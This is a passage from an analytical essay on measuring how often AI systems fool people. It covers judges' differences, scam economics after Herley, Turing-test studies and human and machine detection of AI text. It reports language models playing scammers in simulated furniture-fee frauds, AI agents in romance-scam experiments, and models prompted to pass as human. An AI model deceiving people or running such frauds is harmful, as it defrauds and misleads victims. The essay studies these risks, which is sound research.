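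Giving each judge a separate conversation removes this cause, but not shared beliefs, such as the idea that machines never make spelling mistakes. If five judges who are each right 60% of the time all rely on that one cue, their combined verdicts should get a weight of 0.176, not 0.880. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping judges whose errors go together, finding the best rule within each group, and then weighting the groups. They also describe an extreme case in which one of three judges is always wrong and nobody knows which, so a unanimous verdict must be wrong.

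### Judges as a sample of the people at risk

Once the question is about harm, what matters is how often each person meets the system and how much they lose when it fools them. If person i has eᵢ contacts, a fooling rate of pᵢ and a loss of lᵢ each time, then

expected harm = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ × lᵢ

The mean fooling rate alone predicts this total only if fooling rates are unrelated to exposure and loss. A referendum campaign may come close to meeting this condition if it reaches everyone about equally often, because every vote counts equally.

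Fraud probably doesn't meet the condition. Suppose System B's easily fooled tenth receive five times as many contacts as everyone else. Instead of 30%, the fooling rate per contact is then

(0.1 × 5 × 84% + 0.9 × 1 × 24%) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 45%

If those people also lose twice as much each time, the expected loss per contact is 0.75 of an ordinary loss. Multiplying the mean fooling rate by the mean loss per person would give 0.33, less than half the true figure. The error can also go the other way. If the easily fooled tenth mostly stay offline and receive a fifth as many contacts as others, the fooling rate per contact falls to 25%. None of this affects System A, which fools everyone equally often.

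It also matters whether harm accumulates. Some frauds can happen to a person only once, for example because the first one empties their bank account. If each system contacts everyone five times, System A fools 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of people at least once. System B fools almost all of the vulnerable tenth and 75% of the others, or 77% overall. B therefore has fewer victims than A, despite the same mean, because many of its successes are against people it has already fooled.

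Before a system is released, nobody knows how much each group will be exposed to it, and records of real use can supply those figures only afterwards. The missing figures don't justify assuming equal exposure, which is also a guess. A researcher can publish the fooling rate for each group along with the mean, so that others can apply exposure figures when they have them.

### Attackers who choose their targets

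Exposure isn't always accidental, because a fraudster decides whom to spend time on. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, models that decision. A fraction d of the population is "viable", meaning that an attack on them brings a net gain of G. Everyone else yields nothing and wastes the cost of an attack, C. Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, attacking everyone is profitable only when the gain from a viable target is more than 99 times the cost of attacking someone who isn't. Otherwise the attacker must choose targets using some imperfect sign of who is likely to pay.

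Selecting victims gets much harder as viable people get rarer. Herley considers an attacker who can rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and who gains nine times what an attack costs. When a tenth of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy catches 82% of viable people, or 8.2% of the population. When only a hundredth is viable, it catches 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

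This would explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, which most people associate with scams. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence afterwards takes hours. An absurd opening puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so those who reply are the most promising targets. A panel drawn from the public would find that the email fools almost nobody, and the mean fooling rate would make it look harmless, even though the scammer chose the wording to put off people who would never pay.

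Herley's model therefore supports using the tail average rather than the mean. It doesn't support using the worst judge, because extremely rare victims are often not worth looking for. Suppose one person in 100,000 is viable, the gain is 100 times the cost, and the attacker's ranking is right 95% of the time. In a population of 200 million, the most profitable strategy reaches only about 70 of the 2,000 viable people.

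There is little evidence for the model. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counts how often emails mention Nigeria but has no data on which emails make money. Perhaps most senders are poor beginners copying a cheap old format, while a few better-funded scammers do well with subtler stories. That would undermine Herley's explanation of the emails, but not the arithmetic for when selection is profitable.

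#### What happens when conversation is cheap

The result depends on C, which language models have made very small. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that people other than the most gullible would therefore become victims too, since scammers would no longer have to limit how many conversations they held.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten language models each played a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee of $70 in advance, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, including the simulated buyers. Even if each victim pays only $35, attacking everyone is profitable when more than about one target in 2,300 pays. If each conversation cost $20 of a person's time, a figure Herley uses as an illustration, 29% of targets would have to pay $70 for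 the attacker to break even. Squire's figure leaves out the cost of accounts and listings, so the real threshold is higher than one in 2,300, but probably still far below 29%.

Squire's buyers were language models instructed to be more or less trusting, so their behaviour doesn't show how often people would pay. In conversations where the seller went along with the scam, the credulous buyer paid 89% of the time and the guarded one 21%. Under Herley's assumptions about cost, a scammer would want to avoid guarded buyers, but at 1.5 cents a conversation, trying to scam them is well worthwhile.

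AI may also be starting to automate longer frauds. In the seven-day experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people complied with an AI agent's request 46% of the time and with a human operator's 18% of the time. Romance scams of this kind have depended on large numbers of workers, many of them trafficked.

If cheap AI lets attackers talk to everyone, the most easily fooled are no longer the only people at risk, and the mean becomes a better guide to the number of victims. But cheap AI could also have the opposite effect, by helping attackers find the easiest victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that an attacker who has broken into someone's messages could use a language model to pick out the contacts most susceptible to phishing, though it did not test this. Better targeting matters most when something other than conversation limits the number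 of thefts. Herley's example is the "mules" whom criminals recruit to move stolen money. A fraudster with enough mules for only ten thefts a week will still want the ten easiest victims.

### When one person is enough

Some attacks succeed if they fool even one person. An intruder trying to get into a company's network may need only one employee to type a password into a fake page. If 20 employees each have a 5% chance of doing so, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

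Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls this arrangement a weakest link, as distinct from cases where everyone's effort adds up and "best shot" cases, where the strongest effort decides the outcome. An office can be more than one of these at once. If a single report to the security team is enough to block the fake page, and each of the 20 employees has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that someone does is 88%. The company's safety then depends on whether the report comes before the mistake.

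The worst judge is the right summary of a weakest-link risk only when that person is much worse than the others. Suppose one employee has a 62% chance of giving away a password and the other nineteen have a 2% chance each. The mean is 5%, and the chance that at least one of them does is 74%. Training the first employee to match the others would lower it to 33%. If all 20 had a 5% chance, the mean would be the same, but making one of them immune would lower the risk only from 64% to 62%.

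An employer therefore needs to know about individual employees. A researcher testing an AI system does not know who works where, but the mean is enough if a company's staff are a random draw from the population. If the population's mean rate is 5% and each of 20 employees receives one message, the expected chance of a breach is 64%, however unequal people are. Some companies will happen to employ several gullible people and others none, but these differences average out.

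*The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects that well-designed systems are not chains, because engineers build in spare capacity, as they do with aeroplanes, so that one failure is not a disaster. In the office, a second person might have to check every request that fools an employee. If each of these requests has a 5% chance of fooling the checker, the chance of a breach falls from 64% to about 5%. This is a good reason to add a second check, but many offices don't have one, and the calculation again assumes independent errors. A message convincing enough to fool a careful employee may well fool the checker too.

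Shared errors, by contrast, lower the original 64% risk. If all 20 employees would react to a given message in the same way, the attacker gets one chance instead of 20, and the risk is 5%.

### Priority to the worst off

So far the aim has been to predict how much harm will occur. Someone might also care about who suffers it, and think System B is worse than System A because System B puts a few people at much greater risk.

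The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they would have to care about every position, since they might end up in any of them. Rawls thought they would accept inequalities only where these benefit the worst off, which he called the difference principle. The rule of making the worst position as good as possible is called maximin. If we apply maximin to fooling rates, we consider only the judge fooled most often, and so choose A.

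The economist John Harsanyi started from the same thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. According to *Original position arguments*, he held that people who know nothing about their position should treat each one as equally likely and maximise their expected welfare. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the judges has a 30% chance of being fooled by A and the same chance of being fooled by B. If the loss is the same for everyone, that person has no reason to prefer one over the other.

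Prioritarianism falls between the two. Parfit describes it as giving priority to people who are worse off, even when this makes the total benefit smaller. A simple version would average the squares of the fooling rates instead of the rates themselves. Lowering someone's rate from 80% to 70% then counts five times as much as lowering someone else's from 20% to 10%. Two trials per judge are enough to estimate this average, using the share of judges whom the system fools both times.

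A prioritarian would want to know about losses and circumstances as well as fooling rates, because a rich person who falls for every scam may need less protection than a poor person who falls for one. Fooling rates are also risks rather than outcomes. If 100 people meet each system once, A and B will both fool about 30 of them, and the two groups of victims will be equally large and equally badly off afterwards. B therefore looks worse only to someone who gives priority to people with worse prospects. McCarthy, who defends the central idea of prioritarianism but argues that the view itself fails, notes that early discussions of it mostly left out risk.

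#### Should one extreme case decide for everyone?

A system might fool one person in a million every time and everyone else 1% of the time. Maximin ranks it below A, which fools everyone 30% of the time. Choosing A would expose nearly a million people to thirty times the risk to lower the risk for one. Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions, and this looks like an example.

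Rawls can reply that this misuses the principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of fairness is "very different" from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The difference principle is also meant for the basic structure of a society, not for decisions as small as releasing a chatbot. This reply protects Rawls's theory, but it also means the theory gives little direct support to judging a system by its worst result.

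The other summaries that give weight to the easily fooled avoid the problem:

| System | Mean | Worst judge | Top-tenth average | Chance of fooling a random judge twice in two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one in a million always, the rest 1% of the time | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| A: fools everyone 30% of the time | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| B: fools a tenth 84% of the time, the rest 24% | 30% | 84% | 84% | 12% |
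| Fools everyone 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 40% | 16% |

Only the worst-judge summary ranks A as the most dangerous system. The top-tenth average and the average square both rank A as safer than B, but they differ on how B compares with the system that fools everyone 40% of the time. The top-tenth average ranks B as more dangerous because it ignores the other nine-tenths of people, who are much safer with B. The average square counts them and ranks B as safer. Statistics can't settle which ranking is right, because that depends on how much extra risk most people should bear to protect a few.

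A judge can score worst in a short test through bad luck, which is another reason not to let the worst judge decide. But someone whom a system really fools every time still deserves protection, even if they are one in a million. A bank can protect that person by delaying large transfers from their account, without keeping the system from everyone else.

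## Turing tests with ordinary judges

The choice between the mean, the tail average and the other summaries matters only if real judges differ. Turing tests are a good way to check, because researchers can count how often a machine fools each judge. Several teams have recently run such tests with students or members of the public and found large differences between groups of judges. There is much less evidence about differences between individuals, mostly because few people have judged the same machine more than once.

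### Early rules for choosing judges

Turing's 1950 prediction concerned an "average interrogator", which could mean the average over all interrogators or a typical person. The two readings can give different results. The judges of the imaginary System B are right 70% of the time on average, so B just meets Turing's figure. But nine out of ten of them are right 76% of the time, so B falls short on the second reading. Turing wrote that experimenters could use several interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right, but he didn't discuss the difference between the two readings.

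In a 1952 discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. Its members would judge "quite a number of times", sometimes facing a real person, and the machine would have to fool a "considerable proportion" of them. Turing didn't specify the proportion. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) points out that he also said the jurors should not be experts on machines.

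Vague rules for the Turing test allow generous verdicts. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, based on Turing's 70% figure. Like Jones and Bergen, Temtsin and colleagues don't think Turing meant the figure as a pass mark. They add that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its poor conversation.

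The philosopher Ned Block had raised a more basic worry in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA spotted keywords and turned the user's sentences back into questions, yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block concluded that a more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost anyone. He thought that how easily such programs fool people depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines. Judges could also err by rejecting an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

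Block objected to the idea that intelligence consists of passing the Turing test. If it did, a machine could become intelligent by meeting a more gullible judge. His objection has less force when the aim is to measure how well a machine deceives the public. It still implies that people who know more about AI should be harder to fool, which can be tested.

#### A panel of three

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to settle on exact rules, because they had a bet on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out. A committee picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, so the panel spends 24 hours on interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

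- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

The second condition protects against a panel that calls everybody human, because even credulous judges have to put the candidates in order.

Both conditions also limit the influence of any one judge. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of fooling one judge and a 10% chance of fooling each of the other two. Its average chance of fooling a judge is 37%, but its chance of fooling at least two of them is only 17%.

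The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the middle judge. If the committee replaces one of the two careful judges with a second gullible one, the computer's chance of meeting the first condition rises from 17% to 83%. The rules require the committee to choose judges "using its best judgment" but don't specify how much the judges should know about computers.

### Students and online workers

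Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used far more judges, from two populations. They tested 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21) and then 158 workers (average age 39) from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness whom another judge had to tell apart from a machine. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 of them.

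The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Some versions of the language models had a persona, meaning they were prompted to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The table gives each system's win rate.

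| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

All six systems did better against the Prolific workers than against the undergraduates. Over all games, the workers picked the machine as the human 53% of the time and the undergraduates 39%. The gaps were largest for LLaMA-3.1, and too large to plausibly be due to chance. For the version with a persona, the gap was 19 points (95% interval roughly 7 to 32).

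The choice of judges also changed some of the verdicts. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, provided judges can still detect ELIZA. By this rule, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 passed with both groups when given a persona. Without one, both models passed with the Prolific workers but failed with the undergraduates. A researcher who reported only the win rates across both groups, 36% and 38%, would conclude that both models had failed and miss that the Prolific workers could not reliably detect them.

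If a machine passes whenever its win rate is not significantly below 50%, passing is easier in a small study. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed after winning 42% of its 76 games against Prolific workers, because luck could explain a shortfall of that size. It would have failed with the same win rate over 300 games. A stricter rule requires the machine to win significantly more than half its games, which is harder to show with a small sample. GPT-4.5 with a persona met this rule in both groups of judges, and LLaMA-3.1 with a persona met it only among the Prolific workers.

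#### Why did the students do better?

Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates had more in common with the people they were questioning. They could ask a fellow student about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, which would be harder for a machine to answer. Prolific workers were also more likely to ask about emotions or try to get the witness to say something taboo, while undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions. But among games with the same tactic, the undergraduates were more accurate for all but one tactic, so their choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap.

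The comparison can't show that students are better judges in general, because the human witnesses changed along with the judges. Perhaps the Prolific workers were just as perceptive but faced human witnesses who seemed less human. A machine acting like a slangy teenager might have passed as human more easily against a 39-year-old answering carefully for pay. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need each group to judge the other group's witnesses.

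ELIZA's 23% win rate is a similarly ambiguous measure of how many judges were gullible or inattentive. Some probably were, but Jones and Bergen found that many chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One judge doubted that an AI would be so rude. These judges were reasoning about the evidence, but from an outdated idea of what machines are like.

#### One meeting per system

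Jones and Bergen also asked the judges about themselves. None of the answers, including those about age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots, predicted accuracy in both groups. Undergraduates who thought they had done well were in fact more accurate, but this was not true of the Prolific workers. Accuracy was related to gender, the number of games already played and how intelligent the judge thought AI was, but only among the Prolific workers. With so many variables, chance alone would produce a few associations that appear in one group but not the other. The results don't support Block's expectation that people who know about machines are harder to fool, at least when people rate their own knowledge.

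Jones and Bergen conclude that the ability to detect the machines is "relatively homogeneous among the population", but their survey can't support so strong a conclusion. People may differ a lot in ways that age, education and chatbot use don't capture, and the two groups already differ by 14 points. In a panel drawn half from each group, that gap alone would give the judges' true rates a standard deviation of about 7 points.

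The design also prevents a direct check of whether some judges are easier to fool than others. Across a judge's four games, the software chose one opponent from each of four categories, and each persona system had its own category, so each judge met GPT-4.5 with a persona about once. Its 73% win rate is equally consistent with it fooling everyone 73% of the time and with it always fooling 73% of people and never fooling the rest. In the first case, everyone would be equally easy to fool. In the second, more than a quarter of the public would be immune, and researchers could learn a great deal by studying them.

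The data could also show whether the same people keep doing badly whatever machine they face. Each judge gave about four verdicts on four different systems. With 284 judges, an analysis that allowed for how convincing each system was would probably detect a standard deviation in general skill of about 14 percentage points or more. Jones and Bergen's article doesn't estimate this standard deviation, but they have published the transcripts and verdicts, so anyone can try.

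### Does more time help?

Judges in these experiments may differ little only because five minutes gave none of them time to show any skill. The journal version of Jones and Bergen's study, published in May 2026, added an experiment with 205 Prolific workers and games of exactly 15 minutes. The median game had 44 messages across its two conversations, nearly three times as many as in the earlier games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

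GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of its games, LLaMA-3.1 with a persona won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. LLaMA-3.1 was the only language model in both experiments. Its win rate was 9 percentage points lower than in five-minute games on the same website, but the drop could be due to chance. Again, no survey variable predicted accuracy. Each person judged only two games, so this experiment provides even less evidence about individual judges than the first.

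Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got almost the opposite result. They seated each of 37 judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in front of two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Because Turing wanted non-expert judges, they excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. The judges took 14 minutes on average, and all but one identified the machine.

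Temtsin and colleagues also ran the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Another 37 judges from the same university did no better than chance, with 43% identifying the man. The machine failed badly by Turing's comparison, since judges identified it far more often than they identified the man.

Temtsin and colleagues argue that five-minute limits explain why other teams have reported passes. Their data give this little support, because judges who took longer were no more likely to be right. In Jones and Bergen's later experiment, even 15 minutes wasn't enough for judges to detect either language model reliably. The machine's instructions are a likelier explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language and to answer in at most two sentences. In San Diego, GPT-4o without a persona won only 17% of its games against undergraduates, and adding a persona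 to GPT-4.5 raised its win rate from 28% to 69%. The New Zealand judges may have been good, but GPT-4-Turbo's instructions probably also made it easier to detect.

Temtsin and colleagues collected only one verdict per judge, so they could not tell whether the one person who got it wrong was gullible or unlucky. Even so, the most easily fooled tenth of judges can't have an average error rate above ten times the overall mean, because the other judges' average would then have to be below zero. If the true mean is 1 in 37, or 2.7%, the top tenth's average is at most 27%. But with a sample of only 37, the true mean could be as high as 14%. Ten times that is more than 100%, so the limit would no longer rule anything out.

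### Fifty transcripts each

Live conversations take time to arrange, so each judge gets only a few. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, avoided this limit by having people judge transcripts of earlier conversations. In the two-party form of the test, 111 undergraduates played 616 five-minute games, each with either a human or a machine as the partner. Another 50 people from the same population then each read 50 of the transcripts and decided whether each partner was human. This produced 2,500 verdicts, or about four per transcript.

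The readers were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers recognised 73% of the humans but only 53% of the machines. They identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. However, they judged a version of GPT-4o that was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes to be human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people.

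The choice of summary matters less for a machine that convincing. No judge's fooling rate can exceed 100%, so the top-tenth average can be at most 16 points above the mean. The choice could matter much more for another version of GPT-4o in the study, which had a minimal prompt. Readers called it human 30% of the time, the same mean as the imaginary Systems A and B, so its top-tenth average could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

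Fifty verdicts per reader are enough to measure individual differences fairly well. If all 50 readers were equally skilled, luck alone would give their accuracy a standard deviation of about 7 points. After subtracting the variance due to luck, an analysis could probably detect a true standard deviation as small as 5 points. Readers would also have judged the more common machines several times, which would help show whether one machine keeps fooling the same people. Rathi and colleagues report neither the true spread in accuracy nor how consistently each machine fooled the same people, but they have made the data public. They do report that accuracy was unrelated to readers' knowledge of language models, experience with them or estimates of their own performance, and that readers did not improve with practice.

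#### Agreement between judges

People who read a transcript gave the same verdict as the original interrogator 68% of the time. Agreement among readers of the same transcript was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures show that judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the readers' errors had been independent of the interrogators', the two groups would have agreed only about 54% of the time, given their accuracy rates. The extra 14 points come from things they had in common, such as the words in the transcript and their ideas about how machines write. Some conversations fool most people who see them, so a panel of readers can't correct those errors by voting.

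The other 32% of the time, the reader and the interrogator disagreed about the same conversation. Some of this disagreement must reflect stable differences between people, but some will be guesses that the same person might reverse the next day. To separate the two, researchers could include a few transcripts twice and measure how often readers contradict themselves.

Population also made a difference here. An earlier version of the experiment drew readers and interrogators from different populations. Agreement was only 55%, and readers were 16 points less accurate than interrogators, compared with 4 in the later version. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds have similar ideas about how humans and machines behave. If so, the choice of population may matter more than whether judges can ask their own questions.

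### The Finnish test

Only one of these experiments, run in Finland in May 2026, has a published measure of how much individual judges differed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to struggle in Finnish because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own instructions for passing as a Finn, so that their own skill at writing prompts would not affect the result.

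Each of 36 participants was a judge in one game and a human respondent in another. A judge typed a question, saw two answers side by side, said which they thought was the human's and gave a reason. Judges repeated this at least three times, and about five on average, before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the model passed. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for accuracy, counting an undecided verdict as half right, runs from about 35% to 68%. A machine that judges detect two-thirds of the time could have produced this result.

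The 178 verdicts on individual questions were also close to chance, with 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise them with an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 at chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The ratio varied with the kind of evidence judges relied on.

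| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Grammar, slang and other features of language | 58 | −0.35 |

Language was the most misleading kind of evidence, and 30 of the 36 judges relied on it at least once. In 23 verdicts, the judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only 2 of these were correct. The model had learned to write colloquially, but most of the judges who used this cue didn't know that it could. The categories are somewhat uncertain, because the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the verdicts and settled them by discussion.

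#### How much did the Finnish judges differ?

Segersven and Henttonen also calculated an identification ratio for each judge. The standard deviation across judges was 0.53, which looks large on a scale from −1 to 1, but they don't estimate how much of it is due to chance. The calculation below estimates this from their published figures alone, using the same correction as for fooling rates, which subtracts the variance due to chance.

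Score each verdict as 1 if correct, 0 if undecided and −1 if incorrect. Over all 178 verdicts, the variance of these scores is 0.76. If every judge were equally skilled, the variance of a judge's average over about five verdicts would be roughly 0.76/5, or slightly more because some judges gave only three. That comes to about 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4. Then

estimated variance between judges = 0.53² − 0.40² = 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12

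The corrected standard deviation is 0.35. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, this equals about 17 percentage points of accuracy, almost the same as the 18 points for System B. Equally skilled judges would produce a spread as large as 0.53 in roughly one experiment in a hundred. With 36 judges, the 17-point estimate is still imprecise, and its 95% interval is about 8 to 28 points.

The model's mean fooling rate was about 51%. If judges' true rates followed a bell curve with a spread of 17 points, the most easily fooled tenth would have an average rate of about 80%, so the choice of summary would be important.

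But the 17 points may not measure differences between judges at all, because each judge questioned a different human respondent. A judge whose partner gave vivid, personal answers had an easier task than one whose partner typed a few dull words, so part of the spread comes from differences between respondents.

The verdicts within a game are also not independent. A judge who decides after the first question that the left-hand answers come from a human will probably interpret the next answers to fit that belief, and may repeat the same mistake five times. The calculation counts these as five independent mistakes. A correlation of only 0.2 between the verdicts in a game would explain the whole excess over chance, even if all 36 judges were equally skilled.

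Each judge would need to play several games, with a new human respondent each time, so that a lucky pairing or a wrong first impression affects only one game. Asking more questions in the same game would not solve either problem.

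## Skilled judges and what they can detect

Ordinary judges often fail to pick out the machine, but they may be missing detectable differences. Several teams have now tested whether better judges, both human and machine, can find any.

### Is there anything to notice?

Zhao and colleagues break the problem into three parts. Encoding is the information in a text about who or what wrote it. Readout is a judge's use of that information. Meta-readout is the judge's ability to say which clues they used.

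The texts were short answers to a psychological test called Strange Stories, in which people explain why a character lied, joked or misunderstood. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't spot the machine by its mistakes. They paired human answers with answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, making about 120 pairs for each model. More than 3,800 people each judged one pair.

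To measure encoding, they scored the answers on 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typos, and trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to guess which answer in a pair was human. It was right 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-5. Length was the best clue to GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos.

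The table shows readout as sensitivity (d'), with the approximate share of correct verdicts in brackets. Each GPT model judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

| Judge and question | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People, looking for the machine's answer | 1.36 (78%) | 0.77 (66%) |
| People, looking for the human's answer | 1.10 (73%) | 0.27 (56%) |
| GPT model, looking for the machine's answer | 0.79 (67%) | 2.09 (92%) |
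| GPT model, looking for the human's answer | −1.11 (27%) | 2.01 (90%) |

The percentages are estimates. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from only eight verdicts. They used a correction that caps d' at about 2.6, so GPT-5's scores of about 2 are close to the maximum.

People did worse against the newer model, partly because they still treated a long answer as a sign of a machine, which no longer worked. GPT-5, by contrast, was nearly as accurate as the classifier. Frequent chatbot users relied more on punctuation and typos and did better, but only when they were looking for the machine's answer.

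When GPT-5 was the machine, people were correct about 10 percentage points more often if asked to find the machine's answer than if asked to find the human's, even though finding one identifies the other. Turing tests usually ask for the human, so they may understate what judges can notice. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whichever question it got, so it was usually wrong when asked for the human's.

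Zhao and colleagues measured meta-readout by comparing the clues in judges' written explanations with the clues that predicted their choices, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People judging GPT-4's answers scored about 0.63. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored 0.30, lower than the people who judged the same pairs. It named many of the right clues in its explanations but reversed what some of them indicated. For example, it described detail as a sign of a machine but treated it as a sign of a human when choosing. Anyone who wants to know how a machine judge works should therefore analyse its verdicts as well as its explanations.

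The classifier shows that GPT-5 can be distinguished from a person, at least for these answers, although the 56% figure alone might suggest that the two are almost indistinguishable. Whether they are indistinguishable depends on the judge, so one better judge is enough to refute the general claim.

A classifier's accuracy is only a lower limit on the information in a text, because the classifier may be measuring the wrong features. Judges may still be able to tell texts apart when a classifier can't. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot, after warning half of them that a detector would scan the result. In 1,999 comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time, although the two groups' pieces did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. With so few writers, one or two lively writers in the warned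 group could explain the result.

### Machine judges on the San Diego conversations

Zhao and colleagues did not tell the GPT models to imitate people, but Jones and Bergen did in the three-party Turing tests that GPT-4.5 passed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave machine judges 557 pairs of transcripts from those tests, and the judges had to identify the conversation in each pair that was with a human.

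| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, did better than any of them, scoring 89% overall with no drop for machines with a persona. So the transcripts contained enough information to identify the machines that passed, but the human judges missed it.

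GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while both language models identified it every time. Hager and colleagues explain that GPTZero relies on the statistical patterns of language models, which ELIZA's canned replies lack. The two language models also had the advantage of being newer than the machines they judged, and they may have been trained on similar output.

Machine judges have since improved a lot, at least on longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 language models on essays, news, fiction and other documents. Accuracy at telling human from machine prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. False alarms have become very rare, with Gemini 4 Carbon flagging one of 9,687 human documents as machine-written.

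Those documents averaged about 750 words, and a persona that answers in five words gives a judge much less text to examine. Fine-tuning can also make a model's writing harder to detect. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that the detector Pangram caught 97% of passages by models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of passages by models fine-tuned on one author's books. The paper tested an older version of Pangram, so a current one might do better.

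### People who can spot machine writing

Some people are also very good at detecting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid five people to label 60 nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o. Four did about as well as chance. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did almost as well. Luck can't plausibly explain all five high scores, though it might have explained the first alone.

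These five experts caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, which gives a d' above 3. The non-experts caught 57% but also flagged 52% of the human articles, for a d' of about 0.1. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4. Non-experts tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

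The experts then judged 240 more articles, some of which the researchers had disguised. Across all 300, their majority verdict was wrong once. Individual results were less consistent, and the table shows how often each expert mistook machine-written articles for human-written ones.

| Source of the articles | Mean of the five experts | Worst judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 0% |
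| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 5% | 13% | 0% |
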